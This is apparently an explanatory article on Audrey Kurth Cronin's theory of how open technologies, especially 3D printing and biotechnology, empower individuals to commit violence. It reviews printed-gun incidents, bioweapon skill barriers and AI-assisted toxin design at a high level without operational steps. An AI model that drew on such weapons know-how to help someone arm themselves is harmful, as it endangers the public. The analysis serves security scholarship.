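# Audrey Kurth Cronin on 3D printing and biotechnology as means of violence

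## What does Cronin mean by open technology and lethal empowerment?

Audrey Kurth Cronin is an American scholar of terrorism and technology in war. According to Carnegie Mellon University, she has been the founding director of its Institute for Strategy and Technology since January 2023, after working in the US government and teaching at Oxford, Georgetown and American University. Her main books are *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), on the decline of terrorist campaigns, and *Power to the People*, which Oxford University Press published in hardback in late 2019 and in paperback in 2022.

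*Power to the People* is about what Cronin calls lethal empowerment, in which individuals and small groups gain a capacity for violence that states once monopolised. The technologies she connects with it include 3D printing, in which a machine builds an object layer by layer from a digital design, and biotechnology, especially the newer tools for reading, writing and editing genetic code. She fits both into one general theory of how commercial goods become weapons.

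### Closed and open revolutions

Cronin classifies periods of rapid technological change by who has access to the new technology. In a closed technological revolution, states or scientific elites restrict access. Her usual examples are nuclear weapons, radar and jet fighters, which are expensive, hard to build, and dependent on long government programmes that require security clearances. In an open technological revolution, anyone may buy the new technologies, alter them and find new uses for them. Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, describes twentieth-century military innovation as mainly closed and that of the twenty-first century as mainly open.

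She dates the change to 1993 and attributes it to deliberate American policy. In the optimism after the Cold War, the US government gave commercial developers technologies that taxpayers had financed for decades. ARPANET, a government research network, became the Internet, and the main components of the smartphone also came from government programmes. Companies then sold the results worldwide, including to American adversaries.

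Cronin argues that the nuclear age is a poor guide to today's open technological revolution, and that the second half of the nineteenth century is a better precedent. Amateurs and professional scientists then worked side by side, and the public could buy wiring kits, chemicals and explosives at a hardware store. Alfred Nobel experimented with nitroglycerin in a shed behind the family home before he patented dynamite in 1867. Guglielmo Marconi built his radio in an attic, and the Wright brothers designed their aeroplane in a home workshop. By Cronin's reckoning, each invention cost less than $1,000, none came from a government programme, and all three later became very important in war. Even before dynamite became important in war, anarchists and other revolutionaries used it for bombings and assassinations, and the new telegraph cables and mass-market newspapers spread news of their attacks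 around the world.

Cronin says that open technologies "diffuse" through sales and imitation, as railways, radios and cars did. She takes the idea from Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how innovations spread through a society. Officials speak instead of the "proliferation" of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, a word that suits a small number of controlled items whose movements governments try to track. The term "dual use" allows for two kinds of user, civilian and military, but in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* Cronin counts four: professionals, "prosumers" (consumers with near-professional skills), hobbyists and ordinary consumers. She prefers "multiuse" because any of them may discover a use that the designer never considered.

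According to Cronin, open technologies now let individuals and small groups perform three functions that used to require a national army: mobilization, reach and systems integration. Mobilization means bringing people into a fight. The Islamic State (ISIS) used social media to recruit more than 40,000 members, as the criminologist Boyd Brown notes in Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), *Roundtable XII-14*, a set of scholarly reviews of Cronin's book with her reply. Reach is the ability to project force. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, describes a 24-hour period in which ISIS flew 70 drone missions and almost stopped Iraqi forces from moving. Systems integration means making several complex systems work together. In a peaceful example, students at the University of Virginia printed a drone and steered it with an Android phone's navigation system for less than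 $2,500.

Cronin says that private groups do these things less well than armies, "not at the same level of competency, but good enough to kill". Much of her argument depends on this modest standard.

### The twelve traits

An open revolution puts thousands of new products on sale, and violent groups ignore nearly all of them. Cronin wants to predict which ones they will adopt. The political scientist Deborah Avant, writing in the roundtable, traces her approach to Clayton Christensen, the business scholar who described how cheap and simple products can upset markets that superior products dominate. In the conclusion of the book Cronin lists the traits that make a technology attractive to violent non-state actors, meaning people or groups who use violence without belonging to a government. The physicist Ruth Howes quotes the list in a review for APS, the American Physical Society, but leaves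 out cheapness, which Hammes includes. Together they give twelve traits, most of which Cronin's own historical cases illustrate:

- Accessible: ordinary people can get hold of it, as they could once order explosives through the mail.
- Cheap: dynamite at one time sold in Oregon for thirty-six cents a pound.
- Simple to use: conscripts could quickly learn to take a Kalashnikov rifle apart and put it together again.
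- Transportable: one person can carry it, and the Kalashnikov was shorter and lighter than comparable rifles.
- Concealable: an attacker can hide it until the last moment, as assassins did with small dynamite bombs.
- Effective: it does enough damage for the attacker's purpose, even if an army owns something better.
- Multi-use: it works in many settings and for many ends, most of them lawful.
- Not cutting-edge: earlier buyers have already found and fixed its faults.
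- Bought off the shelf: the user needs no laboratory and no special order, as with a hobby drone.
- Part of a cluster of technologies: it gains from combination with others, as dynamite gained from the telegraph and the popular press.
- Symbolically resonant: the sight of it carries a message beyond the harm it does. The Kalashnikov appears on the flags of Mozambique and Hezbollah.
- Given to unexpected uses: insurgents in the 2000s set off roadside bombs with garage-door openers.

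Cronin deliberately leaves technical superiority off the list. The weapons she has in mind are usually worse than those states own, but they matter because so many more people can have them.

Avant points out that nearly every trait on the list is also a trait of a good consumer product. Smartphones and bicycles have most of them. The traits may therefore explain why a weapon caught on without helping to predict which new products will become weapons. A group can also choose a technology and then fail to make it work. Howes finds the list the most valuable part of the book's conclusion and thinks it fits recent digital technology very well, but she does not think Cronin makes a strong case that terrorists can carry out the attacks in question.

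### The evidence from dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Good data on terrorism begin around 1970, and most research on terrorist technology covers only the period since then. Cronin suspected that the past fifty years might be unrepresentative. In her reply to Law and colleagues, she says that *Power to the People* came out of ten years of data collection. She and a team of graduate assistants compiled two databases, which Stiles (2023), in a review of the book, calls the Political Violence Innovation Database and the Terrorist Innovation Database. The historian Randall Law, who introduces the roundtable, praises her for posting such data on her website, where other scholars can check and reuse them.

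Her best-known finding concerns dynamite. Of 1,291 reported bombings, Hammes writes, the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives. Stiles gives a distance of 200 miles, but for attacks in Europe alone, so the two figures need not conflict. Cronin's explanation is commercial. Railways and mines wanted dynamite, governments were reluctant to restrict something so useful, and imitators evaded Nobel's patents until there were as many as 125 varieties on the market. Bombers used what was for sale nearby. (Regulation later helped to reduce the bombings in Europe.)

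The pattern fits her account, but it is weaker evidence than it may appear. A circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,000 square miles, an area larger than England. Manufacturers also had reason to build near the industrial regions that bought explosives, and those regions had many discontented workers and political targets. We cannot tell from distance alone how much of the violence came from the supply of dynamite and how much from other things industrial regions had in common.

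The Kalashnikov, or AK-47, is a harder case for the theory because it came out of a closed system. The Soviet army adopted the rifle in the late 1940s, and Stalin guarded it so closely that he did not supply it even to his North Korean allies during the Korean War. Newspapers around the world first showed it in 1956, in the hands of a Hungarian insurgent. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, then began using it to win over allies and to pay for things, since the rouble had no value abroad. Within a few years factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were producing it, and Yugoslavia had copied it without permission. Insurgents everywhere took it up because it was cheap, reliable and simple. Cronin estimates that it spread five to ten times as widely as its nearest rival, the American M-16.

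She connects that spread with rebels' growing success. According to figures Brown takes from the book, rebels won 34.9 per cent of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55 per cent after 1950. Cronin warns that the rifle is only one reason for the rise. In the same period, the European empires ended and the superpowers' rivalry gave many rebels a rich patron.

The Kalashnikov is perhaps more useful for understanding openness than for understanding rebels. It began as a state secret and became the most widely distributed firearm in history. "Closed" therefore describes a technology at a particular time, and the government that closed it may later open it.

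Both cases are also successes, which Cronin chose for their exceptional effect on political violence. Studying only successes would not show what separates them from failures. In her reply to Avant, Cronin points out that the book also examines explosives that failed to catch on as dynamite did, including guncotton, gelignite and ballistite, another of Nobel's inventions. She says it also examines firearms that failed to catch on. Some of these rivals were technically better but still did not spread in the same way.

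### Are dynamite and a rifle good analogies for a printer?

Matthew Ormsbee, a US Air Force captain, doubts that dynamite and the AK-47 can support the conclusions Cronin draws from them. In his review of *Power to the People* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, he calls it "a significant leap" to move from those two cases to 3D printing, social media and civilian drones. Dynamite was made to blast things apart and the rifle to kill, so nobody had to repurpose them very far. Ormsbee also finds it unbelievable that their inventors could not have foreseen violent uses.

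He is at least half right about foresight. Nobel made dynamite for construction and may not have pictured anarchists throwing it at heads of state. But Mikhail Kalashnikov designed an infantry weapon, so at most he could have failed to predict who would end up using it.

Cronin's comparison with the failed explosives offers a better defence of the analogy itself. Gelignite and guncotton were also destructive by design, so if destructiveness explained why dynamite spread, they should have spread too. They did not, so the explanation must lie in price, availability and the other traits, which a printer or a drone can share. Read this way, the analogy is about how a technology spreads through a population and leaves open what effects it has there.

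In both historical cases, however, the object was dangerous from the start, so neither can show that a harmless tool will become dangerous. Cronin needs modern examples for that, and her best is drones, because ISIS did turn cheap commercial aircraft into weapons that troubled an army. A printer is one step further removed, because it harms people only through what someone makes with it. Whether it is "effective" in her sense depends on the quality of what it produces, which the history of dynamite can't help us judge.

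### Where printing and biotechnology appear in her work

Cronin's *Power to the People* covers 3D printing briefly in chapter 8, which is on the "open innovation of reach" and is mostly about drones. The contents page of the paperback edition lists the topic under the heading "Everyone Manufactures Everything with 3D Printing". In her reply to Law and colleagues, Cronin says that pages 226 to 229 of the book discuss right-wing and extreme libertarian groups who share files for printed firearms.

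No chapter title or subheading in Cronin's *Power to the People* (2020) mentions biotechnology. The publisher's description of the original edition lists robotics, cyber weapons, 3D printing, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence. For the 2022 paperback, the publisher added synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts and organisms) to that list. The paperback also has a new epilogue, but the contents page gives no subheadings for it, and the new description does not prove that Cronin added a discussion of synthetic biology.

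But her interest in it predated the paperback. In 2020 Cronin listed CRISPR, a gene-editing method, alongside 3D printing as a product of open innovation, and noted that the public could buy simple gene-splicing kits. In the same article she grouped biological weapons with nuclear and chemical ones, as things that proliferate. Biology therefore falls on both sides of her main distinction, with the tools in the open system and the weapons in the closed one. She made these points only in passing, though, in an article about how the American military should adapt to commercial innovation.

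## How much does 3D printing add to the threat of armed violence?

3D printing has helped some people get guns they could not have bought, but so far it has played only a small part in terrorist killings. Police around the world have found printed guns or gun parts in several hundred cases, nearly always before anyone fired a shot.

### What Cronin expects from printing

Cronin treats 3D printing mainly as a way to extend terrorists' reach. Hammes writes that she examines how printing is converging with drones, robotics and autonomous systems. Stiles mentions that a small drone can be printed or bought cheaply. Cronin also discusses the groups that share files for printed guns.

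The book's abstract makes a much larger claim by listing 3D printing among five technologies that have given ordinary people "access to weapons of mass violence previously monopolized by the state". A printed pistol is not a weapon of mass violence, and states never had a monopoly on pistols. The claim makes sense for 3D printing only when printing is combined with other technologies, as in a drone with printed parts that carries explosives.

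In their notes for *The Dark Side Of Decentralization*, a podcast interview with Cronin, the hosts of Your Undivided Attention warn that decentralised printing would let anyone print weapons at home. In her blog post on terrorist innovation, Cronin accepts that most attacks rely on familiar tools, including guns, bombs, vehicles and knives, but argues that open innovation in general is "gradually affecting" what terrorists decide to do.

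Neither Hammes nor Stiles reports a date by which Cronin expects 3D printing to matter. A forecast of gradual change is hard to refute because almost any growth will fit it. It is easier to check whether printing has armed people who would otherwise have had no gun, and whether more people have died as a result.

### What a shared file changes

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, an American group founded by law student Cody Wilson, published the digital files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed parts. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. Two British journalists printed the parts and carried them onto a Eurostar train, and politicians and newspapers warned of hijackings. Police forces test-fired the pistol and, according to Dass in *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, found that it could kill despite its limitations.

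Someone who wants a factory-made gun normally needs a seller, who may be legally required to check the buyer's background. The gun's serial number also helps police trace it later. Someone who prints a gun avoids the check, and the gun has no serial number. The file is free to copy and easy to send across borders, and a government that bans it cannot recall the copies. Printers have also become cheap. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague reports that entry-level models sell for as little as $200.

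But the maker still needs ammunition, usually some metal parts, and a lot of time and skill. Rueben Dass, a terrorism analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that the process is "not as easy as 'Download-Print-Shoot'". In RSIS's *The Rise of 3D-Printed Firearms* (2024), he adds that a well-built printed gun can be almost as good as a factory-made one, but a badly built one is severely limited. The amount of work also depends on local law. Most of the United States regulates only one component of a gun, so makers there can buy the rest, while Europeans have to produce more of the weapon themselves.

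Homemade guns are much older than 3D printers. The Polish resistance made submachine guns in a Warsaw workshop during the Second World War, and paramilitaries on both sides made guns in Northern Ireland. Printing lowers the skill required and lets one good designer help thousands of strangers make guns.

### How well do the twelve traits fit?

The judgements in this table apply Cronin's theory to printed firearms. They are not her own.

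| Trait | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Strong | It is open to people who cannot buy a gun legally |
| Cheap | Strong | It costs a few hundred dollars, plus the printer |
| Simple to use | Weak | It is easy to fire but hard to make well |
| Transportable | Strong | One person can carry it, like any small gun |
| Concealable | Strong | The owner can hide the manufacture as well as the gun |
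| Effective | Mixed | It can kill at close range but may jam |
| Multi-use | Weak | The printer has many uses, but the gun has one |
| Not cutting-edge | Strong | Printing dates from the 1980s, and hobbyists have been improving gun designs since 2013 |
| Bought off the shelf | Mixed | Shops sell the printer, but someone has to make the gun |
| Part of a cluster | Strong | It depends on file sharing, online forums and cheap printers |
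| Symbolically resonant | Strong | It stands for defiance of governments and gun laws |
| Given to unexpected uses | Mixed | Guns were an unexpected product of printers, but people use them as they use other guns |

Three of the less certain fits with Cronin's theory (multi-use, off the shelf and unexpected uses) are traits of the printer rather than the gun. The theory therefore explains the spread of printers better than the spread of printed guns.

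Printed guns are unusually strong symbols. Stephan Balliet, who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in 2019, wrote that he wanted to prove that improvised guns worked. He also owned a factory-made gun, so he did not choose homemade weapons simply because he had nothing else. Many enthusiasts treat the late designer of the most popular printed carbine as a martyr for the right to bear arms.

Printed guns' lack of simplicity is a more serious problem for the theory. An army could quickly train a conscript to use a Kalashnikov, but the owner of a printer has to become a competent gunmaker first. Newer designs require less work, so this obstacle may shrink.

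A printed gun is a poor substitute for a rifle but much better than no gun, so its usefulness depends on what else a buyer can get. Dass estimates that a gun costs about £5,000 on the European black market, while a printed one costs at most a few hundred pounds. He sees no reason for jihadist groups in the Middle East and North Africa to print guns, since they can easily get conventional weapons.

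### The record since 2013

The most detailed record of far-right cases contains 35 incidents from January 2017 to June 2024. Each had to involve a right-wing motive and a clear intention to print guns or gun accessories. Possessing the files was enough, even if the suspect never printed anything. The researcher who compiled the record read newspapers in six languages every day and also used court and police records. Cases rose from four in 2020 to 11 in 2023.

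In 12 of the 35 cases, the suspects had only the files. In 19, police or the press said printing was part of a plan for violence, ranging from shooting at property to a massacre. Britain had the most cases, nine. Its strict gun laws may push extremists towards printing, but its prosecutors also readily use terrorism law against people who merely have the files, and that alone would raise the count.

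Very few of these plans led to an attack. In Dass's collection, which runs to March 2024, police stopped 19 of 20 far-right cases before anyone fired. The exception was Halle, where Balliet failed to get into the synagogue and then killed two people nearby. Most of his guns were homemade, with some printed parts, so even the best-known attack is only partly an example of the use of printed guns. Dass believes a malfunction reduced the number of casualties.

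Dass's wider database includes ordinary crime and counts any reported arrest, raid or discovery involving a printed gun or component. In March 2024 it contained 165 cases, of which he classed 60 per cent as criminal and 15 per cent as terrorist. By August 2025 the total had nearly doubled to 325 (Dass 2025, *Gen-Zs and Ghost Guns*), though he relies mainly on the media and warns that more reporting may explain part of the increase. A separate forensic study of 186 cases, which *Daring AM* describes in the trade publication 3DPrint.com, also found a sharp rise from 2021.

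Many of the people involved are very young. Dass found 80 cases since 2018 in which the suspects were under 25, and 19 of these had links to terrorism. Someone fired the gun in only eight of the 80, mostly by accident or without planning to.

The killing of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, brought printed guns to wide public attention in December 2024. Police found a printed gun when they arrested Luigi Mangione, the man accused of shooting him, according to the Associated Press report *Luigi Mangione was found with a 3D-printed ‘ghost gun’* (Fortune, 2024). Dass calls the killing the first high-profile assassination with such a weapon. In video of the shooting, the gun seems to jam several times, but Thompson still died.

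The cases of 2025 and 2026 are mostly plots and arrests:

- In September 2025, US prosecutors charged Andrew Scott Hastings, a former National Guard member, with trying to supply al-Qaeda. According to Elkind (2026), in *3D-Printed Warfare*, he tried to send more than 100 printed devices that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. His contact was an undercover agent.
- In the same month, police in Washington state arrested a 13-year-old over threats of a school shooting and found 23 firearms, several of them printed.
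- In October 2025, Belgian police arrested three young men in Antwerp who reportedly planned to attack politicians with explosives carried by a drone. They found a 3D printer and believed that the men meant to use it for drone parts.
- In October 2026, Clark (2026), in *New From FBI Files*, reported for the conservative site RedState that Thomas Crooks had printed pistol parts before he tried to kill Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in 2024. The gun he fired there was an ordinary rifle.
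- In November 2026, German authorities suspected a schoolboy of printing a weapon for an attack on a mosque, according to the Russian outlet Moskva 24 (2026).

The Antwerp case is the closest to what Cronin describes, because the printer's role was to extend the attackers' reach. It had a precedent in 2023, when a British court convicted Mohammad Al-Bared, a student in Birmingham who had used a printer to build a drone that could carry a bomb or a chemical weapon for ISIS. Elkind thinks jihadists find printing especially attractive for drones. For now, he sees printed weapons as an addition to their arsenal and expects knives, vehicles and conventional guns to remain their usual choice.

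Insurgents in Myanmar have gone further than any of these plotters. After the army seized power in 2021, resistance fighters took up printed guns because they were cheap and easy to make, and used them to ambush soldiers. These cases noticeably raise Asia's share of Dass's database. Unlike a plotter in Leeds or Halle, the fighters had comrades to help with the work and operated in territory where the police could not simply raid a workshop. They also had few other ways to arm themselves. Even a poor gun can be useful in an ambush if the ambusher captures a better one with it, as Chechen fighters did with their homemade submachine guns.

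### Can terrorists really carry out these attacks?

In her review for APS, Howes objects that Cronin "does not make a strong case that terrorists can actually launch such attacks". Her objection covers all the technologies in the book, and the evidence on printed guns is mixed. Halle and Myanmar show that people can fight and kill with weapons that include printed parts, but neither case gives much support to the idea that these weapons allow mass violence that only states could once inflict. In Halle, Balliet wanted to kill as many people as possible, but a locked door and faulty guns greatly limited what he could do.

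The high failure rate mostly measures policing, not whether printed guns work. By July 2024 Dass put it at 95 per cent of all incidents, criminal ones included, but he counts a case as a failure when police step in before anyone fires. Some of the interrupted plots were well advanced, according to *The Growing Threat of 3D-Printed Firearms in Far Right Networks* (2025), an overview from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate.

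The same figures also leave out many people who gave up. A 17-year-old in Singapore who planned to attack mosques considered printing a gun but dropped the idea, citing "cost and technical issues". His case is known only because police caught him for the rest of the plot. Daniel Harris, a British teenager convicted of terrorism offences, tried to print a gun and produced nothing that resembled one. If others gave up without being caught, the technical failure rate could be much higher than any count suggests. Howes is probably right about the average would-be attacker, but she is wrong if she means that a determined and skilled one cannot succeed.

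### Wider access and more violence are different claims

There is good evidence that access has widened. Teenagers now make weapons that once required a workshop and training. Police in Ontario submitted five privately made firearms for tracing in 2020 and 213 in 2023, although that category includes guns made without a printer. Criminals have benefited more than terrorists, and some make guns for others. Britain's National Crime Agency reports in *Armourer who built 3D printed sub-machine gun jailed* that one of them was sentenced to 13 years and eight months.

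The evidence that printing has increased violence is much weaker. Terrorist violence rose in the United States in 2025. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counted 39 attacks and 35 plots, and WaterISAC's summary of the review gives 50 deaths, about four times as many as the year before. Attackers or plotters used firearms in 69 per cent of the incidents, but that figure covers firearms of every kind. The deadliest attack of the year, in New Orleans, killed 14 people with a vehicle.

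In Western Europe, too, guns have overtaken explosives in right-wing incidents, with most of the change coming after 2017 (ICCT 2024). The change was already under way when printed guns were still very rare, so printing cannot have started it. Pauwels and Herbach, in *Buy It, Steal It, Print It*, studied 118 cases between 2019 and 2024 in which European right-wing extremists acquired firearms. Some printed their guns, while others bought them legally, turned to illegal markets, or stole them from the army and police.

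3D printing causes an additional death only if it arms someone who could not have found another weapon, or makes an attack worse than it would have been. Some far-right plots may meet the first condition, since 13 of the 19 violent ones involved no other type of firearm. But 11 of the 19 also involved explosives, giving many of the plotters another way to kill. In at least six of the 23 cases in which suspects tried to make or obtain a printed gun, they already had conventional guns.

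Printing may do more harm in the United States by making ordinary guns more dangerous. The conversion devices that Hastings allegedly tried to send to al-Qaeda cost under $5 to make. Dass lists several fatal shootings in which American teenagers used such devices, but he does not establish that every device was printed. The role of printed devices in terrorism cases is also uncertain. Steven Carrillo, an Air Force sergeant who killed two people in California in 2020, was a customer of a man who sold more than 600 printed conversion devices. It is unclear from the court papers and press reports whether Carrillo used one in the attacks.

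## How likely does she think misuse of biotechnology is, and by whom?

Cronin thinks terrorist groups are unlikely to cause mass casualties with traditional biological weapons in the near term. She worries more about trained scientists, careless or unethical experimenters, and people secretly working for hostile states. She doesn't give probabilities or dates, but describes a worst case in which an engineered pathogen kills millions of people and threatens all of humanity.

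She set out these views in a 2022 article for CTC Sentinel, a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy.

### Why she thinks biology has opened up

Cronin starts from the fact that genetic code has become easy to read (sequencing), write (synthesis), alter (gene editing) and share online. In the twentieth century, states kept dangerous organisms in a few secret laboratories. She cites the weapons specialist Seth Carus, who counted no more than eight state biological weapons programmes running at the same time between 1915 and 2015. Private companies now drive much of the progress in biology, and their work is much harder for governments to monitor.

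Cronin thinks biology is following the path of computing. Tom Knight, one of the founders of synthetic biology, was a computer engineer who worked on ARPANET, went back to school to study biology in the 1990s, and set up a biology laboratory inside MIT's computer science department. Companies in his field treat the four chemical letters of DNA as code and try to program cells like computers. Cronin compares one of them, Ginkgo Bioworks, which owns a huge database of biological material, to Microsoft. But hobbyists never stopped writing and sharing free software, and she sees the same thing happening in biology.

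Laboratory equipment is also becoming smaller, cheaper and easier to use, as computers did when they shrank from mainframes to smartphones. When Cronin checked prices online, a kit for engineering bacteria cost $169 and a home genetics laboratory less than $2,000. Community laboratories such as Genspace and BioCurious let members of the public do experiments. Bioprinters, which build up layers of living cells, combine biotechnology with 3D printing. Cronin predicts that they will "soon" be as available as desktop printers and says that in theory they could help someone produce or deliver a biological weapon.

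Cronin believes the most dangerous threats will come from combining biology with other fields, especially AI and data science, so a specialist who watches only biology will miss them.

### Whom she worries about

Cronin writes that amateurs "do not have the tacit knowledge to produce a serious threat," despite the cheap kits she describes. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing the work and can't fully learn from written instructions.

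She also thinks the danger from terrorist groups using known agents has fallen. Al-Qaeda can no longer try to build such weapons, and ISIS has lost the university in Mosul where it experimented with chemical ones. Groups that want to kill or frighten civilians are more likely to use small explosives, which are much easier to get. She expects traditional biological weapons to appear mainly in state-sponsored assassinations and other small, targeted attacks.

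Her main historical evidence is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group whose members included highly trained scientists with their own laboratories. The group worked on biological weapons for years, but they failed. It did more damage with sarin, a chemical nerve agent it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring more than 1,000. If Aum couldn't make biological weapons work with those resources, a less skilled group would probably fail too.

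But Cronin also warns that terrorism in the last four decades of the twentieth century is a poor guide to how bioterrorism will develop. Aum's failures, which date from that period, show how hard the work was in the early 1990s, but we need other evidence to judge how much easier it has become.

The new risks, in her view, come mostly from three groups:

- Insiders, meaning knowledgeable scientists with questionable motives.
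- Unethical or careless experimenters, including partly trained graduate students who may not foresee what their work could do.
- Proxies, meaning people or groups that a hostile state secretly supports.

Her main example of unethical experimentation is He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who edited the genes of twin girls before their birth in 2018 to make them immune to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2015, other Chinese researchers had caused an outcry by trying to edit a human embryo in a dish, and many scientists had urged researchers to go no further. Cronin concludes that professional norms and peer pressure can't reliably police the field.

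The case supports that conclusion, but it has little to do with wider access. He was a professional scientist, not a hobbyist with a cheap kit, and he wasn't trying to make a weapon. His case shows that a skilled person may ignore the rules of his profession, but not how often such a person would want to hurt strangers.

The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 are a stronger example of an insider attack, though Cronin doesn't discuss them. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the training, equipment and material that outsiders find hard to get.

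Cronin also raises a danger from states. The Chinese company BGI has collected genetic data through prenatal tests taken by 8.4 million women. She says China could theoretically use such data to design pathogens aimed at genetic weaknesses. She adds that this risk "should not be overstated", because people within any population vary so much genetically that targeting them would be difficult.

### Why she wants biology in a category of its own

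Governments often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. Cronin grouped biological weapons with nuclear and chemical ones in 2020, but by 2022 she wanted biological weapons treated separately. She argues that biology is changing much faster than the other three fields, and that someone may create an organism that no treaty covers and no official knows to look for. Counting past incidents or tracking a fixed list of agents would not reveal that danger.

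Her most striking example comes from chemistry. In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, tested how someone might misuse its technology. In less than six hours, its model listed 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including some it predicted would be more toxic than known nerve agents. Nobody made or tested any of them. Cronin points out that a listed molecule might be impossible to make, unstable or ineffective, and that drug companies using the same approach find very few useful compounds among millions.

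The exercise shows that AI can easily produce ideas for weapons, and that people with good intentions may not have thought about this possibility. But it only weakly supports treating biology separately, because the molecules were chemical rather than biological agents. Cronin concedes in a note that the new tools affect chemical weapons too. She still thinks biology is changing fastest and has the greater potential for harm, because a pathogen can spread from person to person.

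### Does biology really follow the path of computers?

Cronin's comparison with computing works well for prices but less well for skill. People can use a copied program without understanding it, and it does the same thing on every compatible computer. Living material is much less predictable. A researcher who followed two student teams in 2009 found that standard biological parts often failed and that success in one laboratory did not guarantee success in another.

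She is among the researchers quoted by Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a critique of common fears about the field. At a workshop they held, participants suggested aircraft as a better comparison for synthetic biology. Engineers build aircraft from well-understood standard parts, which can make experts more productive but don't enable a member of the public to build and fly a plane.

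Automation may eventually make the computer analogy more accurate. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment, so the person making the request needs much less skill. But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some of its breakdowns, and its demonstrations used only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. In Cronin's terms, AutoDNA looks more like a mainframe than a laptop, because it is a powerful shared machine whose owner can decide who uses it and for what.

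Cronin's wording makes the issue of skill easy to miss. She writes about creating new organisms, "With the right training and hardware, virtually anyone can do that." This seems to contradict her remark that amateurs are no serious threat, unless "the right training" means a lot of training, in which case "virtually anyone" is misleading. Cheap hardware removes one obstacle, but the training still takes a long time.

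Cronin's twelve traits also suggest that most terrorists will keep using bombs, as she expects, though she doesn't apply the traits in the article. Home biology kits have several of the traits, since they are accessible, cheap, transportable and available off the shelf, have many uses, and belong to a cluster of technologies. But as a means of violence, biotechnology is neither simple to use nor reliably effective. Most of the developments that worry her are also cutting-edge, whereas in her theory violent groups prefer tools whose faults other people have already fixed.

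### Is the loss of the skill barrier a myth?

Jefferson and colleagues describe five "myths" about synthetic biology and terrorism. One is that the field is "de-skilling" biology, or removing the need for expertise, which makes it easier for terrorists to exploit. Two others are that amateur biologists could provide terrorists with knowledge and equipment, and that cheap DNA synthesis will make it easier to create dangerous agents. They call these ideas myths because policy debates often treat speculation about the future as if it described the present. They do not mean that the ideas are plainly false, and they do not deny that a threat exists.

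Jefferson and colleagues draw their evidence largely from watching how people learn. One student in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition, hoped to combine computer modelling with laboratory work but gave up the laboratory after a few weeks because there wasn't time to learn the basics. Members of an amateur group in Manchester struggled to handle tiny amounts of liquid accurately, and the more experienced members said the technique had taken weeks to learn. The researchers also found that the amateurs doing more sophisticated work tended to be trained biologists. Many community laboratories had strict safety rules. BioCurious, which Cronin uses as an example of wider access, had a committee to review requests to work with organisms not on an approved list.

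In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) call the opposite belief a myth. Writing for SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, they argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. A novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but think the simplest kinds of misuse would not require it.

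Both sides use iGEM as evidence. Jia and colleagues note that about 7,500 students take part each year, which suggests that many young people can learn laboratory skills quickly. Jefferson and colleagues point out that the teams usually get a lot of help from senior academics. Both are true, and together they suggest that ordinary skills are easy to learn from a teacher. The dispute is therefore about how much someone can learn alone and how much skill a dangerous project demands.

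On the second point, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, thinks most analysts greatly underestimate what is required. She studies weapons programmes at George Mason University and stresses that a dangerous organism still has to be made into a weapon. The Soviet Union sent detailed instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the staff needed five years, and on-site help from the scientists who designed it, to produce it. Some of the necessary knowledge belonged to the team as a whole, so no single member could have supplied it.

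Her evidence shows that written instructions were not enough even for professionals. But the Soviet factory had to produce on a large scale to a military standard, and an individual attacker could settle for much less. Cronin's theory relies on this difference, since she judges a weapon in private hands by whether it is good enough to kill. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments based on tacit knowledge may create false confidence. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can learn more than experts expect, though chemicals, unlike pathogens, do not have to be kept alive.

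Cronin can accept most of what Jefferson and colleagues say because she focuses on insiders. A trained scientist already has the skills that amateurs lack, and a proxy may get expert help from the state that backs it. A lone insider would still lack the knowledge that only a team has, so this reply to Jefferson and colleagues is strongest for small attacks and for groups with outside support.

Emphasizing insiders and state sponsors weakens the link with lethal empowerment, because both were also a danger in the age of secret government laboratories. To show that open technology has increased the danger, Cronin has to argue that companies and universities now give more people the necessary training and tools, with less supervision. That is plausible, since the United States alone awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, according to figures Jia and colleagues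 cite. But this argument is about a growing profession, and it gives much less reason to worry about a teenager with a $169 kit.

### Can AI make up for missing skill?

AI could undermine Cronin's reassurance about amateurs if it gave them the help they would otherwise get from an experienced colleague. Researchers tested this in several studies published in 2025 and 2026 and found large benefits for work on a computer and much smaller ones in the laboratory.

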